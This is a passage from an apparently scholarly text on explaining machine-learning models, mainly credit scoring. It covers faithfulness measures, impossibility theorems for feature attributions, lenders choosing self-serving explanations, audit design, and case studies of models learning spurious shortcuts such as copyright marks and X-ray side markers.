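‖E(f, x) − E(f, y)‖ ≤ δ × ‖x − y‖

The bars measure distance, and δ limits how fast the explanation may change as the record changes. The auditor can look for violations by adding £50 to the applicant's debt, or a month to her credit history, and running the explanation again. Such sampling can find unstable spots, but it cannot prove there are none.

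An unstable explanation may still be faithful to the model. Günther and colleagues imagine functions that follow a straight line overall but have tiny, steep ripples. If a credit score behaved like this as income rose, the gradient at the applicant's income would correctly give the slope of one ripple, which might have the opposite sign from the overall trend. The instability would come from the model, but the explanation would still be useless as a guide to anyone else's case. Conversely, a method that attributed every refusal to debt, whatever the model had computed, would be stable but not faithful.

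Near the cutoff, an explanation method's stability can conflict with good advice, because the right advice may switch abruptly from one applicant to the next. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven that attribution methods whose output changes continuously, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can fail there to show what a person should change.

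Explanations can also change when the bank retrains its model, even if its predictions barely change. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear (carry overlapping information). Suppose an applicant's card balance and utilisation carry nearly the same information. Two equally accurate models may then depend on different features, so a faithful ranking must put balance first for one model and utilisation first for the other. The ranking can stay the same only if it misdescribes a model or leaves the pair unranked. Grouping balance and utilisation into a single factor, as Sudjianto and Burakov do, removes this conflict because the pair no longer needs ranking.

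### Measuring faithfulness

The tests so far can rule out explanations. Researchers compare the remaining ones using numerical measures, most of which alter the input and record how the model's score changes. Shanklin and colleagues set out three common measures. Yeh and colleagues proposed one of them, infidelity, in 2019, and DeYoung and colleagues proposed the other two in 2020 for explanations that select words from a text. Let s be the score in favour of the decision, x the applicant's record, and φ the list of attributions.

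- Infidelity = the average over alterations I of ( φ·I − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )²
- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only the listed features kept)
- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with the listed features removed)

An alteration I lists how much each feature changes, and φ·I is the change in score that the attributions predict. Infidelity is the average squared error of those predictions, so lower is better. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when only the listed features are kept, so lower is better, despite the name. Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when those features are removed, so higher is better. To remove features, DeYoung and colleagues deleted words, while an auditor of a loan application can replace an entry with the reference's value.

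In the small lending model, the refused applicant's log-odds of default are 9.5 above the reference. Three possible two-reason notices give these results:

| Factors listed | Score with them removed | Comprehensiveness | Score with only them kept | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History, delinquency | 2.5 | 7 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Delinquency, inquiries | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| History, utilisation | 5.5 | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

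The notice that lists history and delinquency does better on comprehensiveness, and the one that lists delinquency and inquiries does better on sufficiency. The rankings differ because the combination of short history and high utilisation contributes 4 to the score. Removing history removes that whole contribution, so history counts for 4 under comprehensiveness. Keeping history without utilisation preserves none of it, so history counts for 0 under sufficiency. The Shapley value of history is 2, halfway between. Measuring the score as a probability instead of in log-odds would change the sizes of the differences but not the order of the notices.

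If the bank ranks factors by the effect of correcting each one alone, history and utilisation rank highest. But they have the lowest comprehensiveness of any pair, and removing both has no more effect than removing either one.

Infidelity can give conflicting results depending on which alterations the auditor chooses. The next table compares two sets of attributions, first when she removes one factor at a time and then when she removes every possible set of factors equally often.

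| Attributions to history, utilisation, delinquency, inquiries | Infidelity, one factor removed | Infidelity, any set removed |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 3, 2.5 (correct one factor alone) | 0 | 4 |
| 2, 2, 3, 2.5 (Shapley) | 2 | 2 |

The first set gives the right effect for correcting any one feature alone, but it counts the combined effect of history and utilisation twice when both are corrected. The Shapley values are off by 2 when either history or utilisation is corrected alone, but they are right when both are.

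### Which claim a measure tests

Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements arise because researchers share a general idea of faithfulness, that an explanation should be accurate about the model's behaviour, but fill in its details differently. They favour this account over two others: that researchers have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, or that they agree on what to measure but make different errors in measuring it. Their reason is that a list of features or numbers can be interpreted in more than one way. "Delinquency and inquiries" could mean that the score depends on those factors, which comprehensiveness tests, or that they are enough to produce a high score, which sufficiency tests. Attributions could be predictions of how the score will change, which infidelity tests, or merely a ranking.

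Shanklin and colleagues make the choices visible by rewriting eight published measures in a common form, with a set of altered inputs, a rule for what counts as a favourable response from the model, and a way of combining the results. They also construct a four-feature model and three explanations of it. Each explanation ranks first on a different one of the three measures above, and the one with zero infidelity ranks last on the other two.

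On their account, an auditor should first establish what people will use the explanation for, and then choose a measure that tests the claim this use requires, rather than look for a single correct measure. This seems right, and the loan example shows how much the use can change the verdict. Suppose that the bank approves scores up to 6 above the reference, and that the auditor cares about the decision, not the size of the score. Removing history and delinquency lowers the applicant's score to 2.5, and removing delinquency and inquiries lowers it to 4, so either change would win approval. With only history and delinquency she would score 3, and with only delinquency and inquiries 5.5, so the bank would have approved her in both cases. The two notices that the measures ranked in opposite orders are now tied, because correcting either pair would reverse the refusal and neither pair alone would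 have caused it. If the cutoff were 5, delinquency and inquiries alone would be enough for a refusal, and the notices would no longer be tied.

A faithfulness score also depends on the model, which complicates comparisons between models. The training penalty that El Kacemi and colleagues tested may have worsened sufficiency because the retrained model drew on more words, so no short list could reproduce its prediction. In the small lending model, even the best pair of factors leaves 4 points of the score unexplained in the sufficiency test. An auditor who reported "sufficiency 4" without adding that no other pair does better would make the best available pair look like a poor explanation.

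### An impossibility theorem for attributions

Many users of attributions want to know how the model behaves near a particular case. An applicant asks whether paying off some debt would help, and a developer asks whether the model is sensitive to a feature that it ought to ignore. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a large class of methods cannot be relied on for either purpose. The theorem applies to methods with two properties:

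- Completeness: the attributions add up to f(x) minus the average output over the reference cases.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution is what it would be if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. A simple example shows why completeness can be a handicap, although supporters of these methods often present both properties as guarantees of quality.

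Suppose two models score an applicant using only her debt. She owes £20,000 and the reference owes £10,000. Model A's score rises steadily from 1 at £10,000 to 3 at £20,000. Model B's score rises from 1 at £10,000 to 4 at £15,000, then falls steadily to 3 at £20,000. By completeness, the attribution to debt must be 3 − 1 = 2 for both models. But if the applicant pays off £1,000, her score improves to 2.8 under model A and worsens to 3.2 under model B. The attribution alone is not enough to tell her which will happen.

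The theorem generalises this construction under two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the case, and some of the reference cases lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. Second, for any behaviour near the case that the user wants to distinguish, the class of possible models includes functions that behave that way there and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption. Under these assumptions, for any such behaviour and any number φ, some possible model behaves that way near the case and has an attribution of φ for the feature.

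Now let a user try to tell two behaviours apart, such as a rising and a falling score, from the attributions alone. Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities that she recognises each behaviour when it is present, in the worst case over all models that show it. The theorem is that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each, so no rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a better result than guessing.

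The theorem covers only the worst case, so it leaves open how attributions perform on ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approvals, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and chose 20 test cases. They measured how a network behaved near a case by moving one feature through 20 values within 10% of its range on either side. They then checked whether attributions predicted if the output would rise or fall, and whether they identified the features to which the output was unusually sensitive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and a smoothed form of the gradient sometimes did much better on the tabular data, though not reliably, and every method was close to guessing on the images.

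Shapley values are still correct despite this. In the example, debt accounts for a difference of 2 between the applicant and the reference under both models, and a notice that explains why she scored worse than an approved applicant may need no more than that. The error is to treat the number as a forecast of what happens if she changes something. Developers can also avoid the theorem by restricting the model. If the bank trains its model so that more debt can never improve a score, as Nair and colleagues did with missed payments, model B is impossible. But then the applicant can learn the direction of debt's effect from the constraint, without any attribution.

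Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question and running the model many times. Suppose the output can change no faster than the input, and an auditor wants to know whether moving a feature by up to 5% can change the output by at least 1%. By their formula, five runs at random values detect such an effect in one feature more than 90% of the time and never give a false positive. For ten features varied together, the auditor needs roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so this approach works better for checking a few suspected features than for searching through 130.

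### When a local explanation informs

Günther and colleagues find a similar limit by a different argument, since whether an explanation is informative, as they define it, depends on what the auditor already knows about the model. The table gives the conditions under which four kinds of explanation are informative. An anchor is a rule such as "debts above £15,000 and a history under three years", together with the share of matching cases that receive the same decision.

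| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function whose slopes are limited and cannot change abruptly |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual | Any differentiable function | A function whose output cannot change abruptly |

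For gradient explanations, a limit on the slopes is not enough on its own, but it is enough if the bank also guarantees that the explanation is stable within some distance of the applicant's record. That guarantee is stronger than anything the auditor could establish by sampling.

A faithful explanation can still be uninformative. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. But if those functions can be trees of any depth, we can infer almost nothing about other applicants' contributions from one applicant's exact contributions.

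An auditor therefore needs to know what kind of model she is examining before she can generalise from its explanations. The bank can supply some of this information from its training settings, such as the maximum depth of its trees. But the result for shallow trees applies to single trees, and a boosted model adds up many of them, so the bank cannot rely on that result just because each tree is shallow. The auditor also needs to know how the program searched for a counterfactual. If it found the smallest change that would reverse the decision, then anyone whose record differs from the applicant's by less than that gets the same decision. Most programs instead return the first good candidate from a local search, so someone with a closer record could still get a different decision.

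### Inputs that no applicant could have

Many of these tests rely on unrealistic inputs. Deleting words leaves a fragment that nobody would write, and replacing entries on a form one by one can create a record that no applicant could have. The model was not trained on such inputs, so its output for them may be arbitrary. A large drop in the score might mean only that the altered input was strange. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that this can distort measurements of faithfulness.

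Günther and colleagues construct a case in which two features are always equal in real data. Suppose the bank's form records the applicant's debt twice and the two entries always agree. One model uses only the first entry, another uses only the second, and both give every real applicant the same score. Yet SHAP, which in its usual form mixes entries from different people, attributes the effect of debt to the first entry in one model and to the second in the other. A developer could therefore change a model's SHAP values without changing any real decision, by changing what the model does with records whose entries disagree.

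One response is to remove a feature from the training data, train the model again, and see how much worse it performs. This avoids strange inputs, but it tests a different model. If the bank removed the first debt entry, the retrained model would use the second and perform just as well. The auditor would conclude that the first entry was unimportant, even if the original model had used only that entry.

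This objection is more serious for some claims than for others. "With a northern address she would have been approved" concerns one altered record, and if that record describes a possible person, the model's output for it shows whether the claim is true. The claim that debt contributed 40% of the score relies on an average over many altered records, some of them impossible, and an arbitrary output for any of the impossible ones affects the percentage. The auditor can reduce the problem by changing linked entries together, such as balance and utilisation, and can check for it by counting how many of her altered records break a rule that every real application obeys.

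### What an audit report should state

Several companies sell software that produces reasons for loan refusals. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) is an empirical study of consumer lending by FinRegLab, working with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess. Shanklin and colleagues note that it judges the reasons these tools disclose by different criteria. A tool that does well on one set of criteria may not do well on another, so before a bank relies on a vendor's figure for "accuracy" or "faithfulness", it should ask which claim the figure is meant to support.

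Before giving any score, an audit report should state the explanation's claim in a form that could be false, and say who will rely on it and for what. It should identify the version of the model, the explanation method and its settings, and the reference, with the reason for choosing it. It should also describe how the auditor altered the records and how many of the altered records could not occur in reality. For each measure, the report should include the score of the best possible explanation of the same length, or of a random one, for comparison. It should also list failed tests and any assumptions about the model, such as limited depth, that the conclusions depend on.

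For the applicant in the small lending model, with a cutoff of 6, an entry might read:

The notice lists delinquency and inquiries. Correcting both would have led to approval, because the score falls from 9.5 to 4. Correcting just one of them would not have been enough, because the score falls only to 6.5 or 7. Correcting history or utilisation alone would have led to approval, but the notice lists neither. The bank should therefore not present this notice as advice on the smallest change that would have secured the loan.

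## Explanations supplied by an interested party

Unlike the bank, a refused applicant cannot run the model, so she cannot test the letter explaining her refusal. The bank gains if she accepts the letter, because it avoids a dispute and, if the refusal was unlawful, perhaps a lawsuit. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call a context adversarial when the people giving an explanation and those receiving it have opposing interests.

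A developer who explains a model to find its faults is in what is called a cooperative context. A flattering explanation would hide the faults she is looking for, so when two methods disagree she has good reason to look into both. A bank can explain the same model in both cooperative and adversarial contexts. Its developers explain it to each other to improve it, and its lending staff explain it to applicants who may complain. Even then, the bank and the applicant share some interests, since the bank loses money by refusing good borrowers. Their interests conflict most when the applicant wants to know whether the bank refused her unlawfully.

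### The argument from opposing interests

A complex model calculates a score from an applicant's record, and nothing in the calculation marks one feature as the reason for the result. Any explanation is therefore a summary of the calculation, and there are many reasonable ways to summarise it. The bank can compare these summaries before choosing which one to send to the applicant. She sees only that one, so even if the bank does not lie, she cannot tell whether it chose the explanation for being informative or for being hard to challenge. Bordt and colleagues conclude that in adversarial contexts post hoc explanations can neither justify trust nor help people contest decisions, which are their purposes in law.

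The bank may have many explanations to choose from. On the German loan data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person, each a true statement of the form "You would have been approved if...". The features include personal characteristics as well as credit history. If one explanation changed only a personal characteristic, a bank worried about discrimination claims could truthfully send a different one.

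An interested party has similar freedom in choosing attributions. In a comparison of four methods on one prediction about a person's income, a version of SHAP gave a large share of the attribution to age, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the largest share to capital gains.

The bank also chooses the model. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest on the records of diabetes patients. The two agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each. Explanations ought to differ when models use different features, but they may also differ only because SHAP runs the models on unrealistic records, as with the form that recorded a debt twice. In another example, the SHAP explanations of a tumour classifier with 96% accuracy looked much like those of a classifier trained on random labels. The evidence for these comparisons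 comes from plots of individual cases, which don't show how often such results occur.

Günther and colleagues also cite research showing that a provider can deliberately make explanations hide a model's real grounds.

People often trust experts whose explanations have held up over the years, and an expert who expects to be asked again has a reason to be accurate. Bordt and colleagues point out that this incentive disappears when the two parties deal only once. The applicant gets one letter and may never deal with the bank again. A regulator who reads thousands of letters can more easily punish a false one.

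### Two notices for one refusal

The bank has to choose a method, a reference and a way of grouping factors, and decide how many reasons to give, before it can write to the applicant. In the small lending model, changing the method or the reference alone changed the notice. The table uses Shapley values throughout, with the same approved reference, which has a long history and low utilisation.

| Grouping | Contributions | Notice with two reasons | Notice with three reasons |
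|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate factors | Delinquency 3, inquiries 2.5, history 2, utilisation 2 | Delinquency, inquiries | Delinquency, inquiries, and either history or utilisation |
| History and utilisation as one factor | History with utilisation 4, delinquency 3, inquiries 2.5 | History with utilisation, delinquency | All of them |

Both groupings are defensible. History and utilisation are separate entries in the applicant's credit record, and she could dispute either without the other. But the model counts them against her only when they occur together, so it also makes sense to treat them as one factor. If the bank knows that its utilisation figures are often out of date, it can avoid a dispute about them, without writing anything false, by keeping the factors separate and listing two reasons.

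The choice of reference group can affect an explanation more than errors in the model do. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records using a risk formula they had written, so they knew the true formula. The leading reason for refusal differed between the fitted model and the true formula for about 7% of refused applicants. Replacing a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed with those who most resembled the applicant changed the leading reason for 32%.

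For the simulated applicant with a serious recent delinquency, the second reason also changed with the comparison group. When she was compared with the broad sample, the second reason was the age of her credit record, although her oldest account was more than 24 years old. The researchers had deliberately built in a rule that made young records less risky at high utilisation. When she was compared with people more like her, the age of her record contributed nothing and delinquency came second. The researchers picked her because the change was unusually large.

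Grouping variables also leaves the bank a choice of wording. When Sudjianto and Burakov's block of balance, credit limit and utilisation makes a large contribution, that does not determine which of the three the notice should name. "High balance" suggests that the applicant borrowed too much, while "low credit limit" suggests that other lenders had been cautious with her.

### What applicants can check together

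Applicants might try to make up for their lack of access by pooling their letters, perhaps through a consumer organisation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, calculate how much data this would take. They treat an explanation as a simple rule and a region of similar records where the rule is supposed to match the model. An outsider can test the explanation by finding other applicants in the region and comparing the decisions they received with the rule's predictions.

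The group needs more letters when the regions are smaller, and regions tend to shrink very fast as features are added. Suppose there are 20 unrelated features, and half of all applicants count as similar to our applicant on each one. Then only one applicant in 2²⁰, or about a million, is similar to her on all of them. A group with 10,000 letters would probably find nobody to compare her with. Real features are related, so the true figure would be less extreme, but Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users cannot audit explanations in typical applications with many features. Their proof does not cover Shapley values, which specify no region in which they are supposed to hold.

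These limits apply to people who see only the decisions made about real applicants. An auditor who can submit invented records can create as many neighbours for the applicant as she needs.

### Whether an auditor needs the bank's explanation

Bordt and colleagues think that such an auditor should ignore the bank's explanations. To check whether the explanations reflect the model at all, she must be able to run it, and once she can run it she can test directly for discrimination. They accept that her tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as she, not the bank, designs them. She could still use an explanation method to look for combinations such as the district lender's two-out-of-three rule, if she ran the method herself.

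The bank's letters are still worth checking, because a letter commits the bank to a claim about its model. If the auditor shows that the claim is false, the bank has broken the US rule that reasons must be accurate, whether or not the applicant believed them.

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) reports that US examiners found car-loan companies that had not checked whether their procedures for selecting reasons gave accurate results. Some of the companies' models used more than a thousand variables. Examiners told the companies to test the procedures, and the companies responded with new policies and reports on their validation work, which the examiners were still reviewing at publication. The CFPB writes "institutions" even when a finding concerns only one, so the number of companies is unknown. The examiners found that the companies lacked adequate evidence that the reasons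 were right, not that the reasons were wrong. The lenders were to supply the new evidence themselves, and could choose favourable tests unless the examiners looked closely at how they had tested.

### Fixing the procedure in advance

A bank that settles its procedure before it sees a case cannot tailor the explanation to that case. The procedure must be complete enough for someone else to produce the same letter from the same record, so it must cover the method and its settings, the rule for choosing references, the groups, the number of reasons, how to break ties and the wording. If the method relies on random samples, the bank must also make the sampling repeatable. Depositing a copy of the procedure with its supervisor would prove when the bank settled it.

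The bank could still choose a procedure that generally favours it. The district lender, for example, could announce in advance that it will compare refused southerners only with approved southerners. The procedure should therefore need approval from someone with no stake in the result. Bordt and colleagues doubt that an outsider has objective grounds for preferring one plausible method to another, but a regulator can require a method without proving that it is the only correct one.

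The purpose of a notice also narrows the options. Shanklin and colleagues examined a US bank's proposed procedure for ranking notices of a fixed length by their average Shapley contributions. They found that the legal setting supported some of the bank's choices and left others open. If the regulator settles the open ones, the lender can't settle them in its own favour.

### Rerunning it on the deployed model

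An independent auditor can take a sample of refusals, run the announced procedure on them and compare the results with the letters the bank sent. She needs the records as the bank scored them and the version of the model it used at the time.

She also has to be sure that she is testing the right model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) considers a provider that passes an audit without improving anything, by answering the auditor differently from its real users. The paper proposes a protocol that a regulator would impose to limit how far a provider can do this, but presents it for audits that compare approval rates between groups, not for audits of explanations. A simpler precaution is to rerun the applications of people who still have their decision letters, because the bank cannot change a decision it has already sent. This catches a substituted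 model only if it decides some of those cases differently.

Reruns depend on good records. A bank that overwrites its model every month cannot reproduce the reasons it gave last spring, even if it is honest. For each refusal, it would have to keep the applicant's data, the model version, the reference, the settings and the letter. It should also keep any explanations it produced but did not send. If staff generated 100 counterfactuals and sent one, an auditor could look for a pattern in the 99 they left out.

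### Confidential access

Banks may object that auditors would expose their trade secrets. EU law lets a court or data protection authority see the protected information and weigh the competing interests. *Dun & Bradstreet*, an article on the EU ruling, calls this procedure burdensome.

An authority can check more when it has more access. If it can only run the model and the explanation procedure, it can check whether the two are consistent. With the source code and training data, it can also check that the bank implemented the method properly and used sensible settings. Bordt and colleagues warn that even then it could hardly show that the bank should have chosen a different model of similar accuracy. They also doubt that examiners have the staff to retrain and test a system that a large team built.

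Cryptography might let a bank disclose less. *ExpProof* (2025) describes a protocol in which the provider makes a commitment, which fixes the model without revealing it. The provider then uses a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify a calculation without seeing its secret inputs, to show that it computed the explanation correctly from that model. *ExpProof* adapts LIME for this purpose and shows that the protocol is feasible for neural networks and random forests. Such a proof could assure the applicant that the bank had run LIME correctly, but not that LIME was a suitable method for a refusal notice.

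Bordt and colleagues think a society unwilling to leave lenders any of this discretion has to forbid black-box models and favour interpretable or otherwise constrained ones. If the bank used a published scorecard, the applicant could recompute her own score. The bank would still have to choose a reference to compare her points with before saying which fell short, but she could try other references herself. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research testing this where interests are opposed.

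### Models bought from other companies

A bank that buys its model also receives explanations from an interested party, since the vendor wants to keep the contract. In the British survey mentioned earlier, by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), half of the firms only partly understood their AI because they had bought it from others. Such a firm can pass the vendor's reasons on to an applicant but cannot easily vouch for them.

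Some countries require an independent party to validate a financial firm's models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that this is difficult when vendors are reluctant to explain how a model works or how they trained it. The US guidance of 2011 accepted more testing as a partial substitute for such information, and Japan's regulator accepts that validation may have to use the best information available. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates is stricter and holds that a firm must not consider a model fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it.

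The Emirati rule gives vendors the strongest motive to disclose, because a vendor that refuses may lose the sale. Applied strictly, it would also exclude large language models, which most financial firms cannot afford to build and which nobody fully understands. The Japanese approach lets firms use such models, but a vendor can then limit the validation by disclosing less.

A bank has most influence over the vendor before it signs the contract. It can ask for the right to run altered records through the model, notice of every update, access to old versions, and permission to show the model to an authority in confidence. It has good reason to insist because, as the creditor, it has the duty to give accurate reasons.

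## Looking for wrong or unlawful reasons

An auditor with access to a model can compare its answers with outcomes for a long time without noticing a fault that leaves most answers right. Three well-known cases show how explanations have helped researchers find such faults.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several kinds of model for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A hospital could then admit the high-risk patients and send the others home with antibiotics. Neural networks predicted most accurately. Another model learned readable rules, one of which classed patients with asthma as lower risk.

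The rule described the data correctly. Caruana (2017) explains that doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk and treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek care sooner, so they died less often. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home patients whom intensive treatment was keeping alive. The neural network had learned from the same data and probably contained the same pattern, so the researchers did not consider it safe for patients and used logistic regression instead.

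Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, later predicted pneumonia risk with a generalised additive model. In its simplest form, this is

score = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

where each f is a separate curve for one feature, which a doctor can look at on a graph. The curves showed that a history of chest pain or heart disease also lowered the predicted risk. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana writes that the old neural network had probably learned these patterns too. Nobody knew, because the rule learner had found only the one about asthma.

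Testing on new patients would not have exposed the fault. As long as hospitals treat asthmatics aggressively, new asthmatic patients will also die less often, and a model that predicts this will score well. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers such a model good enough for a health insurer but thinks it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. People could see the pattern because the model was readable, and those who knew how hospitals treat asthma recognised the danger.

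The repair was also easier because each feature had its own curve, which the researchers could edit. If they had deleted asthma from the data and retrained the model, it might have learned the same pattern from other signs of asthma, such as inhaler prescriptions. The case supports readable models more than post hoc explanation, since nobody explained the neural network itself.

### Horses with a copyright mark

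Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used post hoc explanations to compare two image classifiers. Both had to recognise 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network already trained on a much larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector model, an older design that summarises the local patterns in each area of a picture, then adds up weighted evidence.

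The researchers scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high if a classifier ranks pictures of an object above other pictures. Over all 20 objects, the Fisher vector model scored 60% and the neural network 72%. On horses, their scores were close, at 80% and 82%.

The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain individual classifications. This method works backwards through a model and divides its whole output among the pixels. The largest shares fell on the horse and rider for the neural network, but on the lower left corner of the picture, which contained a copyright mark, for the Fisher vector model. The researchers then found similar marks, unnoticed for almost a decade, in about a fifth of the collection's horse pictures.

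They confirmed the finding by editing pictures. When they removed the mark from a picture of a horse, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse. When they added it to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the model classified the car as a horse. Removing the mark barely changed the neural network's output.

The collection's own test pictures could not have revealed the problem, because they had the marks too. Photographs from another source would probably have lowered the model's score, but they would have differed from the originals in many ways, and an engineer would have had to guess which difference mattered. The explanation narrowed the search to one corner of the picture.

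Someone still has to find the explanation that reveals a fault, and there may be thousands to search. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore grouped similar relevance maps automatically and inspected the groups. For horses they found four groups: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the copyright mark in upright pictures, and the copyright mark in wide pictures. The same procedure revealed a fault in the neural network that they had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 types of object by eye. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. Its output changed substantially when they padded the pictures differently.

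### X-rays from different hospitals

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the same way to see what they learned. The 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore perfectly separated positive from negative images.

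The networks did well on unused X-rays from the same sources but lost half their performance on X-rays from Spain. DeGrave and colleagues also trained networks on the Spanish images, which all came from one region, and those networks did badly on the first collection. Simpler models did no better.

Unlike in the other two cases, testing on new data revealed that something was wrong, and the explanations helped to identify what it was. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, as they should, but also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones, and vice versa. This network changed the lungs, but it often changed the side markers and image borders as well.

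The researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray to check whether the classifiers used them. The log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, multiplying the negative image's odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their reported p-values imply that no random swap lowered the positive image's log-odds more than the marker swap did, and only four raised the negative image's log-odds more.

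An external test can also give a false pass. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, in both collections. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, a classifier can use it to do well at a new hospital without detecting disease in the lungs. They conclude that real signs of disease accounted for a minority of their networks' performance. The swaps show that the markers matter but do not measure how much of the performance they explain, so "a minority" is a judgement from several pieces of evidence. Such shortcuts were common, and *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes them as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found so few clinically usable models.

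### When nobody suspects the feature

These are published successes, so they don't show how often people examine explanations and miss a fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting faults. They used hand and knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a small text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images for one class, so that a network could recognise the class by the addition.

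The researchers checked whether each network had learned the planted feature by adding it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted a network as faulty if more than 85% of these images moved to the planted class, and as sound if fewer than 10% did. They then compared explanations of faulty and sound networks, using four attribution methods, a concept-based method and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a result.

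When an image contained the tag, the attribution maps for faulty networks usually highlighted it, so someone who suspected the tag could have found support in them. But the maps also gave the tag considerable weight for sound networks that did not use it, which would have raised a false alarm. Guided Backpropagation, which had proved insensitive when researchers randomised a network's weights, was the best at highlighting the tag and also among the most prone to false alarms. None of the attribution methods detected reliance on the blurred background. A map can show which pixels matter to a network, but blur is a quality of the image rather than an object in it.

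The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some knew in advance which spurious features to look for. The table gives the median ratings. SmoothGrad is an attribution method that averages gradients over noisy copies of an image. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as floppy ears, that the user defines with example pictures.

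| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked without a warning, and that with one, only TCAV led participants to reject the faulty model. SmoothGrad and TCAV do seem to have raised some doubt even without a warning. Participants who saw either one rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, whereas those who saw no explanation rated the two equally. But the faulty model still got a 3, the middle of the scale, and a bank might well deploy a model with that rating from its reviewers.

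*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022) examined whether the explanations lacked the necessary information or people failed to notice it. The researchers replaced the human reader with a classifier that had to tell from an explanation whether the model was faulty. For each planted feature, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on pictures of simple shapes and kept 30 of each for the final test. When the planted feature was a small square, the classifier was right 80% of the time from attribution maps and 89% from influential training images, compared with 50% for guessing. It often succeeded even when the picture did not contain the square.

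Cardozo and colleagues infer that explanations contain substantial information about spurious features that people often cannot see. The result is encouraging, but the classifier had learned from the explanations of 70 networks with the same fault, and an auditor cannot train such a classifier for a fault they have never thought of.

Automatic methods for proposing possible shortcuts have had mixed results. Grouping relevance maps revealed the blue padding. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts images into segments and treats each segment as a possible concept, but it isolated the text tag in only a quarter of the images and did not work for the stripes or the blur. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examines the data instead of a finished diagnostic model. Each of its "detectives" is a network that checks whether one property, such as sharpness,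 separates positive from negative X-rays. The detectives found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. A detective can find a shortcut that a saliency map would not show, but someone must first think of building a detective for that property.

The number of explanations an auditor reads also matters. If a fifth of the horse pictures carry a copyright mark, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one marked picture. If only one in a hundred carried it, the chance would be about 10%.

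### Features that stand in for ethnicity

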